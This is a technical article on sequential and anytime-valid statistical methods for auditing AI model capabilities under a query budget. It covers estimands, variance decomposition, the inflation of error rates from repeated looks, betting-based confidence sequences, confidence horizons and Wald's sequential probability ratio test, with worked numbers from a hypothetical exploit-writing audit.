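# Sequential and anytime estimation for auditing model capabilities under a query budget

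## What a capability audit estimates, and why early stopping breaks ordinary intervals

A capability audit measures what an AI model can do. The auditor gives the model tasks, scores the answers, and reports a success rate and how far off that rate might be. The textbook method for calculating this uncertainty requires the auditor to fix the number of tasks beforehand. Sequential estimation is the branch of statistics that lets the auditor decide when to stop as results come in. Abraham Wald developed its basic technique for testing munitions during the Second World War, but wartime secrecy delayed publication until the war ended, according to Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Medical statisticians adapted the idea to clinical trials, technology companies adapted it to website experiments, and AI evaluators have now taken it up because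 their tests have become expensive. Statisticians call a procedure anytime-valid if it keeps its stated error rate no matter when or why the user stops.

Suppose an evaluator must report how often a model can write a working exploit for a small program with a known flaw. She has 400 such programs and money for 400 attempts. Each program is an *item*, and giving the model an item once is a *query*. She can query the same item more than once. A grader gives each answer a *score*, here 1 if the exploit works and 0 if it doesn't. The 400 attempts, or the money they cost, are her *query budget*. A *stopping rule* determines from the results so far whether she sends another query. "Stop at 400 whatever happens" is a stopping rule, and so is "stop as soon as the model is clearly above 50%", but the second rule breaks ordinary intervals.

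### What the number refers to

Suppose she spends the whole budget and the model succeeds 230 times, or 57.5% of the time. How to interpret that rate depends on the *estimand*, the quantity she means to estimate, and there are at least four candidates.

The narrowest is mean accuracy on these 400 programs. Even this isn't simply 57.5%, since the model may fail tomorrow on a program it cracked today. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore give each item $i$ a success chance $p_i$ and define the target as the average of those chances over the $N$ items in the pool:

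$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The reader of an audit usually cares less about these particular 400 programs than about programs like them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from an infinite, unseen population and takes the mean over that population, $\mu$, as the target. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of its own guidance, calls accuracy on the fixed items benchmark accuracy and the population mean generalized accuracy. The choice of target can change the conclusion. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population, because the population comparison must also account for chance in which items were included in the benchmark.

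A third candidate is latent ability, which is measured on the same scale as item difficulty so that a statistical model can predict success from the two. The guidance in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach alongside the simpler averages.

The last candidate is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model succeeds more than half the time. That may be enough for a decision about release or safeguards. The claim being tested can also be more demanding than one about an average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether every sufficiently common subgroup of inputs reaches a minimum score. The paper also points out that an auditor who searches for hard cases cannot then use those cases to estimate typical performance,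 so the evaluator has to settle the estimand before choosing items.

### Two sources of randomness

If the evaluator ran her audit again she would get a different score, for two separate reasons. She might draw other items, and the model might answer the same items differently. Miller writes the score on item $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that item and $\epsilon_i$ is the noise of a single try, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. With $n$ items and $K$ tries at each, the variance of the estimated population accuracy is

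$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Miller gives the example of a test whose items have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. There $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2] = 1/6$, so the answering noise is twice the item noise. Compared with one try per item, two tries reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More tries can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't reduce the item noise of 1/12.

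Those reductions in variance assume that the number of items stays fixed while the number of queries grows. If an auditor instead has a fixed budget of $B = nK$ queries, the variance of her estimate is $(K\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2])/B$, which rises with $K$. In Miller's example, spreading 400 queries over 400 items gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error is 3.5 points with 100 items and four tries each, and 5.0 points with 40 items and ten tries each. To estimate population accuracy, it is therefore better to query a new item than to repeat an old one, as long as new items are available and cost no more.

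An auditor can easily understate the standard error. If she treats the 400 answers to 40 items as 400 independent results, the usual formula gives 2.5 points instead of the correct 5.0. Treating related items as independent causes the same error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points before allowing for the shared passages and 1.34 after.

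For accuracy on the fixed pool, the usual formula can instead make the interval too wide. If she gives the model every item in the pool, the choice of items adds no error and only the answering noise remains. In the same example, the standard error is then 2.0 points, not the 2.5 the formula gives. NIST shows this happening on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But to claim the narrower interval, she has to know how large the answering noise is, and she can't estimate that from one try per item.

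The split between variance within each question and variance between questions differs from test to test, even when the average score is the same. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their scores varied a lot between questions. On a task that asks whether a logical argument is valid, they were less consistent on each question and their scores varied less between questions. With one try per question, the two tasks would produce equally wide intervals, because the variance of a yes-or-no score depends only on its mean, but repeating each question would help much more on the logic task.

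### The ordinary interval, and the bill for waiting

With one try at each of $n$ independently drawn items and scores of 0 or 1, the ordinary 95% interval for population accuracy is

$$\bar{s} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the observed success rate. For 230 successes in 400 the square root is 0.0247, and the interval runs from 52.7% to 62.3%. Halving its width would take four times as many queries.

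The 95% describes the procedure. If many evaluators ran this audit, each with 400 fresh items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. That probability is the interval's *coverage*. A test of a hypothesis such as "the true rate is 50%" has a *false-positive rate*, the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) explains that a 95% interval is the set of values that a test with a 5% false-positive rate would not reject. The interval therefore misses the true rate whenever the test rejects it.

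All of this assumes that 400 was the plan from the start, but a fixed plan can require a very large number of calls. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks, each with 1,000 items and five repetitions per item, which takes one million calls for a single model. Comparing it with another model or testing the next release takes more. The example is hypothetical, but suites of 200 tasks exist. On Miller's even spread of difficulty, the five repetitions narrow each task's interval from about ±3.1 points to ±2.1, but they require five times as many calls.

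Call counts understate the cost of an audit when each item is a long task that the model works through with tools. Pilditch notes that single tasks in some of these benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 an attempt, the exploit audit costs $80,000. If the model has succeeded on 30 of the first 32 programs, spending the remaining $73,600 will add very little information about whether it succeeds more than half the time. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues report that practitioners often use only 10 to 50 test cases, and decide as they go which cases to use and when to stop.

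### What repeated looks do to the error rate

The evaluator computes the ordinary interval after every 40 answers and stops if it excludes 50%. If the model's true rate is exactly 50%, any such stop is a mistake.

With two looks, at 200 and at 400 answers, each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is about 8%. This is less than the $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, that independent looks would give, because the second look includes all the data from the first. Each further look raises the false-positive rate, though by less and less. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe tabulated the effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, which closely approximates looking at yes-or-no scores in batches of 40. The false-positive rate is 14% with five looks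 and 19% with ten, so after ten looks the evaluator's "95%" interval has coverage of about 81%.

| Number of looks | Pocock: equally spaced looks, normal data | Ludbrook, from the 1969 tables: a look after every yes-or-no result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |

The right-hand column is lower because tests on very small yes-or-no samples can hardly ever reject. Five successes in a row have a two-sided probability of 6.25% under a fair coin, so an exact 5% test cannot reject before the sixth answer. This protection fades as answers accumulate. Statistics in Seattle's blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) re-ran the 1969 calculation as a simulation and found a false-rejection rate of about 26% by 150 answers. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports 37.6% for one scheme of 100 looks but stresses that the rate depends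 on the number and spacing of looks, so an auditor cannot quote a single corrected figure for "peeking".

With no limit on the number of looks, the false-alarm rate reaches 100%. Johari and colleagues state this for anyone who stops the first time a p-value falls below the threshold, however strict the threshold. This happens because early answers have less influence on the test statistic as more answers come in. The test statistics after $n$ and after $m$ answers have a correlation of $\sqrt{n/m}$, which is only 0.1 between 100 answers and 10,000. Each hundredfold extension of the audit therefore adds close to a fresh 5% chance of a false alarm, and an audit without end can be extended this way indefinitely. Statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion, a name that *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) traces to Anscombe in 1954. No real budget allows unlimited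 looks, but an audit of a few hundred queries can realistically have an error rate three to six times the stated one.

Early stopping breaks ordinary intervals when the decision to stop depends on the scores. An evaluator who stops at query 250 because her funder withdrew can still report the ordinary interval. A budget in dollars can cause a mild form of the problem. If failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones, the scores affect how many queries the money buys.

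If the auditor plans her looks in advance, she can keep the overall error rate at 5% by testing at a stricter level at every look, about 1.07% for ten looks. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with putting this older method into a form that clinicians could use. In the exploit audit, it replaces 1.96 with roughly 2.56, which widens every interval by about 30%. The interval after 400 answers becomes 51.2% to 63.8%, still above one half. But the auditor must commit to ten looks before she starts, and an eleventh voids the guarantee. Confidence sequences remove that restriction by giving an interval after every query, with a stated probability that all the intervals are correct at once.

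Adjusting a test's threshold for repeated looks does not remove the bias that early stopping introduces into the estimate. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, part of an online textbook, simulates clinical trials with a true effect of 0.35, ten looks at the data and a properly adjusted threshold. The estimated effect averaged 0.53 in the trials that reached significance and 0.45 across all trials. An audit that stops on a run of successes will likewise tend to overstate the model's capability.

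### The assumption of a fixed model

The calculations so far assume that the same model answers every query and has a single success rate, as do most of the methods that improve on them. Hsu and Shekhar give each item one success chance for the whole audit. Zhou and colleagues assume that scores are independent and identically distributed given the query, and Pilditch requires that the order of the answers within a group carry no information. If the provider replaced the model halfway through the exploit audit, the 57.5% success rate could be the average of 45% for one version and 70% for the other, and not the rate of either.

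## Intervals and tests that stay valid at every query

If the model stays fixed, the evaluator can check the results after every answer without exceeding her chosen error rate. Treating the audit as a series of bets is the easiest way to see how.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Suppose she wants to show that the model cracks more than 20% of programs like hers. She takes the opposite claim, that its success chance $p$ is at most 0.2, as her hypothesis and bets against it with imaginary money. She starts with a wealth of 1. Every success multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and every failure multiplies it by 0.875, so the expected factor per query is

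$$1.5\,p + 0.875\,(1-p) = 0.875 + 0.625\,p$$

This is 1 when $p = 0.2$, less when $p$ is smaller, and more when $p$ is larger. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair at best and she is unlikely to get rich, so getting rich is evidence against the hypothesis.

The two factors come from one formula, $1 + \lambda(x - 0.2)$, where $x$ is the score (1 or 0) and $\lambda = 0.625$ is the size of the bet. She could use any $\lambda$ from 0 to 5, but a larger one could make her wealth negative. She may change $\lambda$ between queries if she sets it before seeing the next answer, because the next factor's expected value is then still at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, whatever the earlier scores were. Statisticians call wealth of this kind a test supermartingale. It is the standard example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is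 true, whenever she chooses to stop.

How much wealth is enough to reject? Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, answers this. If the hypothesis is true and $W_t$ is her wealth after $t$ queries, then

$$P\left(W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose she stops betting the first time her wealth reaches 20. Stopping can't make the game favourable, so her expected wealth after $n$ queries is still at most 1. She holds at least 20 in every run that reached 20, and at least 0 in every other run. Her expected wealth is therefore at least 20 times the probability that she reached 20, so that probability is at most 1/20. The bound is the same for every $n$, so it also applies to an audit with no end.

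Her rule is to reject when her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Here is a run of twelve answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.97 | 2.95 | 2.58 | 3.88 | 5.81 | 8.72 | 7.63 | 11.45 | 17.17 | 25.75 |

She rejects at the twelfth answer. If she continues and her wealth falls back below 20, the rejection stands, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest point her wealth ever reaches. She can also report 1/25.75, or 0.039, as a p-value valid under any stopping rule.

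*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) proves that three guarantees are equivalent: that the error probability is at most $\alpha$ over the whole run, at every stopping time, and at every random time, including one picked with hindsight. The error bound therefore holds even if a reviewer searches the finished log for the most damning moment. This applies to the threshold of 20 but not to the expected wealth, which can exceed 1 if someone picks the peak afterwards.

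### How much to bet

The test is valid whatever the size of the bet, but the size affects how many queries it needs. The factors 1.5 and 0.875 are 0.3/0.2 and 0.7/0.8, the ratios of how likely each answer is under a success chance of 0.3 and under 0.2. (Wald's sequential probability ratio test, covered in the next section, uses the same ratio.) Hsu and Shekhar measure speed in the usual way, by the expected logarithm of the factor, known as the Kelly criterion. By that measure, this bet is the best one if the true success chance is 0.3. If the model succeeds half the time, the 0.3 bet needs about 22 queries to reach 20, while the bet designed for 0.5, which uses factors of 2.5 and 0.625, needs about 13.

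The bigger problem is that a bet aimed at one alternative can easily fail to detect a true rate much nearer the boundary. If the true rate is 22%, the hypothesis is false, but the logarithm of her wealth drifts downwards because gains from successes don't quite make up for losses from failures. She has less than a one in five chance of ever rejecting the hypothesis.

A bettor who doesn't know which bet is right can hedge by splitting her starting wealth among many bets, letting each portion run separately, and counting the total. If each game is fair at best, so is their sum, and Ville's inequality still applies. The portion on the right bet soon dominates the total. This is the method of mixtures, and most of the intervals below come from it.

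### From tests to intervals

To get an interval, she runs one betting game against each candidate accuracy $m$ between 0 and 1, and after every query she keeps the candidates whose games have not made her rich:

$$C_t = \{\, m : W_t(m) < 1/\alpha \,\}$$

Hsu and Shekhar build their intervals for language-model benchmarks this way. Although the method seems to involve an enormous number of tests, it needs no correction for them, because the interval misses the true value only if the bettor gets rich betting against that value. That is a single game, in which the bettor has a 5% chance of getting rich. The resulting series of intervals is therefore a 95% confidence sequence.

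The random draw is what makes the game fair. If she picks each program at random from the pool, the next answer has a success chance equal to the pool's average, even though some programs are much harder than others. If she works through the easy ones first, that is no longer true. (She can deliberately favour some items, but then has to reweight the scores, as a later section explains.)

For scores of 0 and 1 there is a mixture simple enough to do on a calculator. She spreads her wealth evenly over all possible success chances. After $s$ successes in $n$ answers, her wealth against $m$ is

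$$W_n(m) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{s} m^s (1-m)^{n-s}}$$

In other words, she keeps $m$ as long as the count she saw had a probability above $\alpha/(n+1)$ under $m$. Howard and colleagues trace this kind of mixture back to Ville's work in 1939. In the run above, the mixture excludes every rate up to 21.7% after the seventh answer, five queries before the fixed bet rejects. The interval still runs from 34% to 97% after the twelfth answer, mostly because twelve answers provide little information.

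She may also report the overlap of all the intervals so far, since if they all contain the true accuracy, so does their overlap. Howard and colleagues warn that the overlap can become empty, most plausibly because the accuracy is drifting. Intervals that follow a changing average need a different interpretation, described later.

### The normal mixture and the price in width

The most convenient confidence sequence with an explicit formula also comes from betting. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma (a standard bound on how far bounded scores can stray) implies that the factor

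$$\exp\left(\lambda(x-m) - \frac{\lambda^2}{8}\right)$$

has an expected value of at most 1 when the mean score is $m$, for positive or negative $\lambda$. Positive values of $\lambda$ bet that the truth is above $m$ and negative ones that it is below. Now let her spread her wealth over all $\lambda$ in the shape of a normal curve with mean 0 and variance $1/\rho$. Write $S_t$ for the total of $x - m$ over $t$ answers. The integral works out to

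$$W_t(m) = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{t/4+\rho}}\;\exp\left(\frac{S_t^2}{2(t/4+\rho)}\right)$$

Setting this equal to $1/\alpha$ and solving for $m$ gives the normal-mixture confidence sequence:

$$\bar s_t \pm \frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\left(\frac{t}{4}+\rho\right)\log\frac{t/4+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}}$$

Here $\bar s_t$ is the success rate so far and log is the natural logarithm. The constant $\rho$ determines where the sequence is tightest, and the auditor has to fix it before she starts. Howard and colleagues derive the best choice for a given sample size. At the 95% level, it is the planned number of queries divided by about 32.8, so for 400 queries $\rho$ is 12.2.

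Hoeffding's interval for a sample size fixed in advance, $\bar s \pm \sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$, makes the same assumptions, so it is the natural comparison. The table gives half-widths in percentage points and includes the ordinary interval from the last section for a model that succeeds half the time.

| Queries | Ordinary interval, one look | Hoeffding, one look | Normal mixture with $\rho$ set for 400, every look |
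|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 1,600 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

At 400 queries, the confidence sequence has a half-width of 0.076, compared with 0.068 for Hoeffding's interval. Staying valid at every query therefore makes the interval 12% wider, and matching Hoeffding's precision takes about 25% more queries. But Hoeffding's interval is itself loose. The sequence is 55% wider than the ordinary interval at 400 queries, and would need about 960 queries to match that interval's half-width of 0.049. Howard and colleagues report that confidence sequences are generally less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals, and one of their numerically computed boundaries stays within that limit over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

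In the exploit audit, the wider interval changes the conclusion. With 230 successes in 400, the normal mixture gives 49.9% to 65.1%, which just includes one half. The ordinary interval and the one corrected for ten planned looks both excluded it.

Choosing $\rho$ for too small a sample does little harm. The half-width is about 3.0 standard errors at the planned size and only 3.6 at a hundred times that size. Below the planned size, the half-width grows faster relative to the standard error, as the first row of the table shows, so Howard and colleagues advise guessing the planned size low.

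The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from the true mean, implies that intervals valid at every query can't shrink faster than $\sqrt{\log\log t/t}$, while an ordinary interval shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. Some boundaries attain this rate, which is faster than the normal mixture's $\sqrt{\log t/t}$, but in practice their intervals are usually wider. The explicit one that Howard and colleagues give has a half-width of about 10 points at 400 queries, and they recommend it only to someone who badly needs a simple formula.

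### When accuracy is near 0 or 1

The normal mixture uses the largest variance a 0-or-1 score can have, so its formula contains $t/4$ whatever the true success rate. The actual variance of each score is $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 at a success rate of 50% but about 1/100 at 1%. If the model cracks 4 programs out of 400, the interval is $1\% \pm 7.6$ points, so the evaluator can only say that the rate is below 8.6%.

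The betting interval does much better, because a bet against $m$ accounts for the variance that $m$ implies. If the true rate were 8%, 400 attempts would almost never produce as few as 4 successes, and a bettor who backs lower rates would build up a lot of wealth from the failures. The rule with $\alpha/(n+1)$ gives an interval of 0.06% to 4.2%. At 57.5%, the same rule gives 49.0% to 65.7%, slightly wider than the normal mixture, because it isn't tuned to any sample size. The advantage comes from the low variance, so an auditor who expects a middling score gains nothing by using the betting interval.

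Howard and colleagues ran the comparison on simulated data, with 1,000 runs of 100,000 scores for each case. At a mean of 0.5, the Hoeffding-type sequence performed well. At a mean of 0.01, it was far too wide, while a mixture-type betting sequence had about the right width. They also tried scores where most values were small and one in a hundred was very large. The mean is a poor guide to the variance of such scores, and the betting sequence became too wide as well. An empirical-Bernstein sequence worked in this case. It replaces $t/4$ with the sum of squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it, and adds enough width to account for estimating the variance. The last case hardly matters for pass-or-fail grading, but it might matter for graders that give partial credit.

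### Drawing from a finite pool

All of this assumes that programs are sampled with replacement, so the same one can be drawn twice. Most evaluators would rather sample without replacement, which changes the probabilities of later draws.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same program, the pool contains a fixed number $K$ of programs it can crack. After 200 of the 400 programs, the model has cracked 115. If its accuracy on the full pool were 50%, $K$ would be 200, so only 85 successes would remain among the last 200 programs and the fair chance of success on the next one would be 42.5%. The auditor should set the odds of her bet from that figure. If the model keeps succeeding 57.5% of the time, her wealth will grow much faster than it would with odds based on 50%. In general, with a pool of $N$ programs and $s$ successes before query $t$, the fair chance of success on that query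 is $(K - s)/(N - t + 1)$. She can also immediately rule out any $K$ that the answers have made impossible.

The calculator rule also works for drawing without replacement. She keeps $K$ as long as the probability of her count, given a pool with $K$ successes, is above $\alpha/(n+1)$. After 115 successes in 200 draws, the interval is 49.3% to 65.5%, compared with 45.9% to 68.6% for the same answers drawn with replacement. By the 400th program, the interval is a single point.

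That point is the model's score on this one pass through the pool. An evaluator who wants to estimate $\theta$, the average success chance, still has to account for the noise in the model's answers.

### Exact and asymptotic sequences

Every interval so far is exact, meaning its error rate holds at every sample size and not only in the limit. The ordinary interval is approximate, because it relies on the average being close to normally distributed. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) derives the corresponding approximation for results that are monitored continuously.

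Even the definition takes care. One might call a sequence asymptotically valid if the chance that it ever misses, counting only from query $m$ onwards, falls to $\alpha$ or below as $m$ grows. But for any exact confidence sequence that chance falls to zero, even one built to err half the time, so the definition would let almost anything through. Waudby-Smith and colleagues instead require that some exact 95% sequence exists, possibly one nobody can compute, and that the ratio of the two widths tends to 1 with certainty. Their sequence needs independent scores from one distribution with slightly more than a finite variance. Rewritten in the notation used above, with $\hat\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of the scores so far and $r$ a tuning constant, it is

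$$\bar s_t \pm \frac{\hat\sigma_t}{t}\sqrt{(t+r)\log\frac{t+r}{\alpha^2 r}}$$

This method uses the normal mixture but replaces the worst-case noise with the estimated noise. Its appeal is that it covers problems for which no exact interval exists, such as estimating the effect of a treatment from observational data.

The asymptotic interval seems poorly suited to an audit with scores between 0 and 1. At 57.5% accuracy, its half-width after 400 queries is 7.5 points instead of 7.6. At 1% accuracy it is 1.5 points, which looks like a large gain even over the betting interval. But the asymptotic interval saves width mainly when scores have low variance, which is also when the approximation is worst. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 99% and the evaluator first looks at the results after 100 answers. There is a 37% chance that all 100 are correct, in which case $\hat\sigma_t$ is zero and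 she reports an accuracy of 100% with a margin of error of zero. Howard and colleagues simulated nearly the same method, under the label "naive", and it failed to control the false-positive rate at a mean of 0.01.

### When the budget is known beforehand

A confidence sequence stays valid however many queries the evaluator makes. If she has money for only 400, guaranteeing validity at query 40,000 seems wasteful, because the guarantee widens her intervals. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) ask how much narrower the intervals can be if they only need to be valid up to the end of her budget.

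She chooses a first look, at query $m$, and a last possible query, $\Delta m$. In between she may look as often as she likes. The simplest version keeps the form of the ordinary interval and only changes the multiplier:

$$\bar s_t \pm c\,\frac{\hat\sigma_t}{\sqrt t}, \qquad m \le t \le \Delta m$$

The constant $c$ is chosen so that the standardized average stays between $-c$ and $c$ over the whole window with probability 95%. Mathis and Waudby-Smith calculate it by treating the running total of the scores as a continuous random path (a Wiener process), and their formulas need at most one numerical integration. With $\Delta = 1$ there is one look, and $c$ is the usual 1.96. For a window from 40 to 400, $c$ is about 2.85.

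A second version, called linear, makes the half-width proportional to $1/t$, so the interval is very wide early on and narrow at the end. For the same window, the multiplier at query 400 is only about 2.24. At query 40 the half-width is more than 50 points, which rules out stopping that early, and the linear interval becomes narrower than the simpler one only after about 250 queries. The two versions are the continuous counterparts of two classic designs for clinical trials, by Pocock and by O'Brien and Fleming.

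For 230 successes in 400, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | When she may look | Guarantee | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | once, at 400 | large samples | 52.7% to 62.3% |
| Linear horizon | every query from 40 to 400 | large samples | 52.0% to 63.0% |
| Ten planned looks (Pocock) | every 40 queries | large samples | 51.2% to 63.8% |
| Simple horizon | every query from 40 to 400 | large samples | 50.5% to 64.5% |
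| Normal mixture | every query, no limit | exact | 49.9% to 65.1% |
| Evenly spread bets | every query, no limit | exact | 49.0% to 65.7% |

Knowing the budget helps the auditor, but how much depends on how she plans to use it. If she expects to use nearly all of it and only wants the option of stopping a little early, the linear horizon is 14% wider than the ordinary interval and about a quarter narrower than the normal mixture. If she hopes to stop early, the simple horizon is 7% narrower than the normal mixture at query 400, and the gain is larger at the start of the window, where a mixture tuned to query 400 performs worst.

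Mathis and Waudby-Smith report a bigger practical difference in a simulated experiment with six treatments and a window from 500 to 1,500 observations. The horizon separated the best two treatments after about 800 observations, while an asymptotic confidence sequence on the same data had still not separated them at 1,500. In simulations with uniformly distributed scores, the horizons' error rate was almost exactly the nominal level, while the confidence sequences were conservative. Compared with a handful of planned looks, a horizon tends to stop sooner, but the planned looks are somewhat more likely to detect the effect by the end.

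The guarantee is asymptotic, and in the simulations with skewed scores, the error rate settled only when the first look came at around query 100. A model that is right 99% of the time produces very skewed scores, and 100 correct answers would again give an interval with no margin of error. The horizon also can't be extended. If the result at query 400 is suggestive and the funder offers another 200 attempts, the auditor has no valid way to use them, whereas with a confidence sequence she could continue testing.

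## Stopping on a yes-or-no decision about a threshold

Some audits only have to determine whether a model's success rate is above or below a threshold, which can take far fewer queries than estimating the rate to within a narrow interval. Suppose the evaluator's employer will restrict the model if it cracks 30% of programs like hers and release it if it cracks 20%. With the bet against "at most 20%" from the last section, she can stop once she has won enough to conclude that the rate is above 20%. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, she will probably never win that much, and the method gives her no other point at which to stop querying. Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds a second boundary, where she stops because the model is probably no better than 20%.

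### Two rates and two boundaries

The test in Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compares two specific success rates, a lower one $p_0$ and a higher one $p_1$. After $n$ answers with $s$ successes, the likelihood ratio is

$$L_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-s}$$

For 20% and 30%, each success multiplies it by 1.5 and each failure by 0.875, so it is the same number as her wealth in the last section. She stops with the verdict "above" when it reaches $A$ and with "below" when it falls to $B$, where

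$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of ending in "above" when the true rate is $p_0$, and $\beta$ is the chance of ending in "below" when it is $p_1$. With both at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19.

They come from comparing the probabilities of the runs under $p_1$ and $p_0$. Each run that ends in "above" is at least $A$ times as probable under $p_1$ as under $p_0$. Together these runs have probability $1-\beta$ under $p_1$ and $\alpha$ under $p_0$, so $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$. The same argument for the other runs gives $\beta \le B(1-\alpha)$. Wald treated both as equalities, which would be exact if the ratio always landed on a boundary. In practice it goes slightly past, and the real error rates are usually slightly below the nominal ones.

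The expected length is easier to work out in logarithms. A success adds 0.405 to the total, a failure subtracts 0.134, and the run ends near $+2.944$ or $-2.944$. If the true rate is 20%, the average step is $-0.0257$. The run ends at the bottom 95% of the time and at the top 5% of the time, so the average end point is $-2.65$. Wald's equation says that the average end point equals the average step times the expected number of steps, which gives

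$$E[N] \approx \frac{-2.65}{-0.0257} \approx 103$$

If the true rate is 30%, the average step is 0.0282 and the answer is 94. A fixed-sample test with the same two error rates needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}+1.645\sqrt{0.3\times0.7}}{0.3-0.2}\right)^2 \approx 199$$

The sequential test halves the average number of queries. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer queries on average at either of the two hypothesized rates.

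Actual expected lengths are slightly longer than these because of the jumps past the boundary. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) reports exact expected lengths 2.2% to 13.8% above those from Wald's formula at the nominal error rates.

Two papers overstate the savings from Wald's test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to check whether an AI agent still passes 90% of its trials after an update or has dropped to 80%, with error rates of 5% and 10%. Its worked example gives an average of 34 trials for an agent that has dropped, a saving of 69%. Wald's formula gives about 54, and a fixed-sample test needs about 101, so the saving is again roughly half. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) compares 58 sessions for Wald's test of 85% against 95% with 184 for a fixed sample. But the 184 comes from using Hoeffding's interval to estimate a rate to within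 10 points, which is harder than deciding between two rates. A fixed-sample test of the same two rates needs about 90.

### When the true rate is neither of the two

Real models don't sit at exactly 20% or 30%. The table gives Wald's approximations for other rates.

| True success rate | Chance of ending in "above" | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 37 |
| 20% | 5% | 103 |
| 22% | 16% | 135 |
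| 25% | 53% | 160 |
| 28% | 86% | 123 |
| 30% | 95% | 94 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 22 |

Outside the two rates, errors become rarer and the test gets shorter. It can save 80% or 90% of the queries there, which may explain the 78% reduction Bhardwaj measured across three agent scenarios. Between the two rates, the error guarantees don't apply. The test calls a model at 22% "below" 84% of the time, and a model at 25% is about equally likely to get either verdict. So $p_0$ should be the highest rate that the evaluator insists on calling "below", and $p_1$ the lowest that she insists on catching. If missing a 22% model would be a serious failure, 30% is too high for $p_1$. Moving the two rates closer together takes more queries, though. Testing 20% against 25% takes about 378 queries when the true rate is 20%, nearly four times as many as testing 20% against 30%.

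The test is also slowest where the verdict matters least, when the true rate is near 25%. The total then has almost no drift and fluctuates until it reaches a boundary by chance. The average of 160 is still below 199, but single runs can be very long. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) simulated the same situation with normally distributed data. Wald's test averaged 24 observations when one of the two hypotheses was true and 42 when the truth lay midway between them, and one run took 384.

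Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT, from 1976, fixes this. It compares a value between the two hypotheses with each of them separately, and stops as soon as it can reject either. Any average score is evidence against at least one of the two, so the test has a maximum length. For yes-or-no data, *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* notes that the 2-SPRT helps reduce the average sample size when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. In the simulation, a version with about the same error rates as Wald's test averaged 37 observations when the true rate was midway between the hypotheses and 27 when it equaled either one, and could never take more than 79.

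### A budget adds a third outcome

With a budget of 100 queries and a true rate of 25%, about six in ten audits will use every query without reaching a boundary. The correct verdict for those audits is "undecided".

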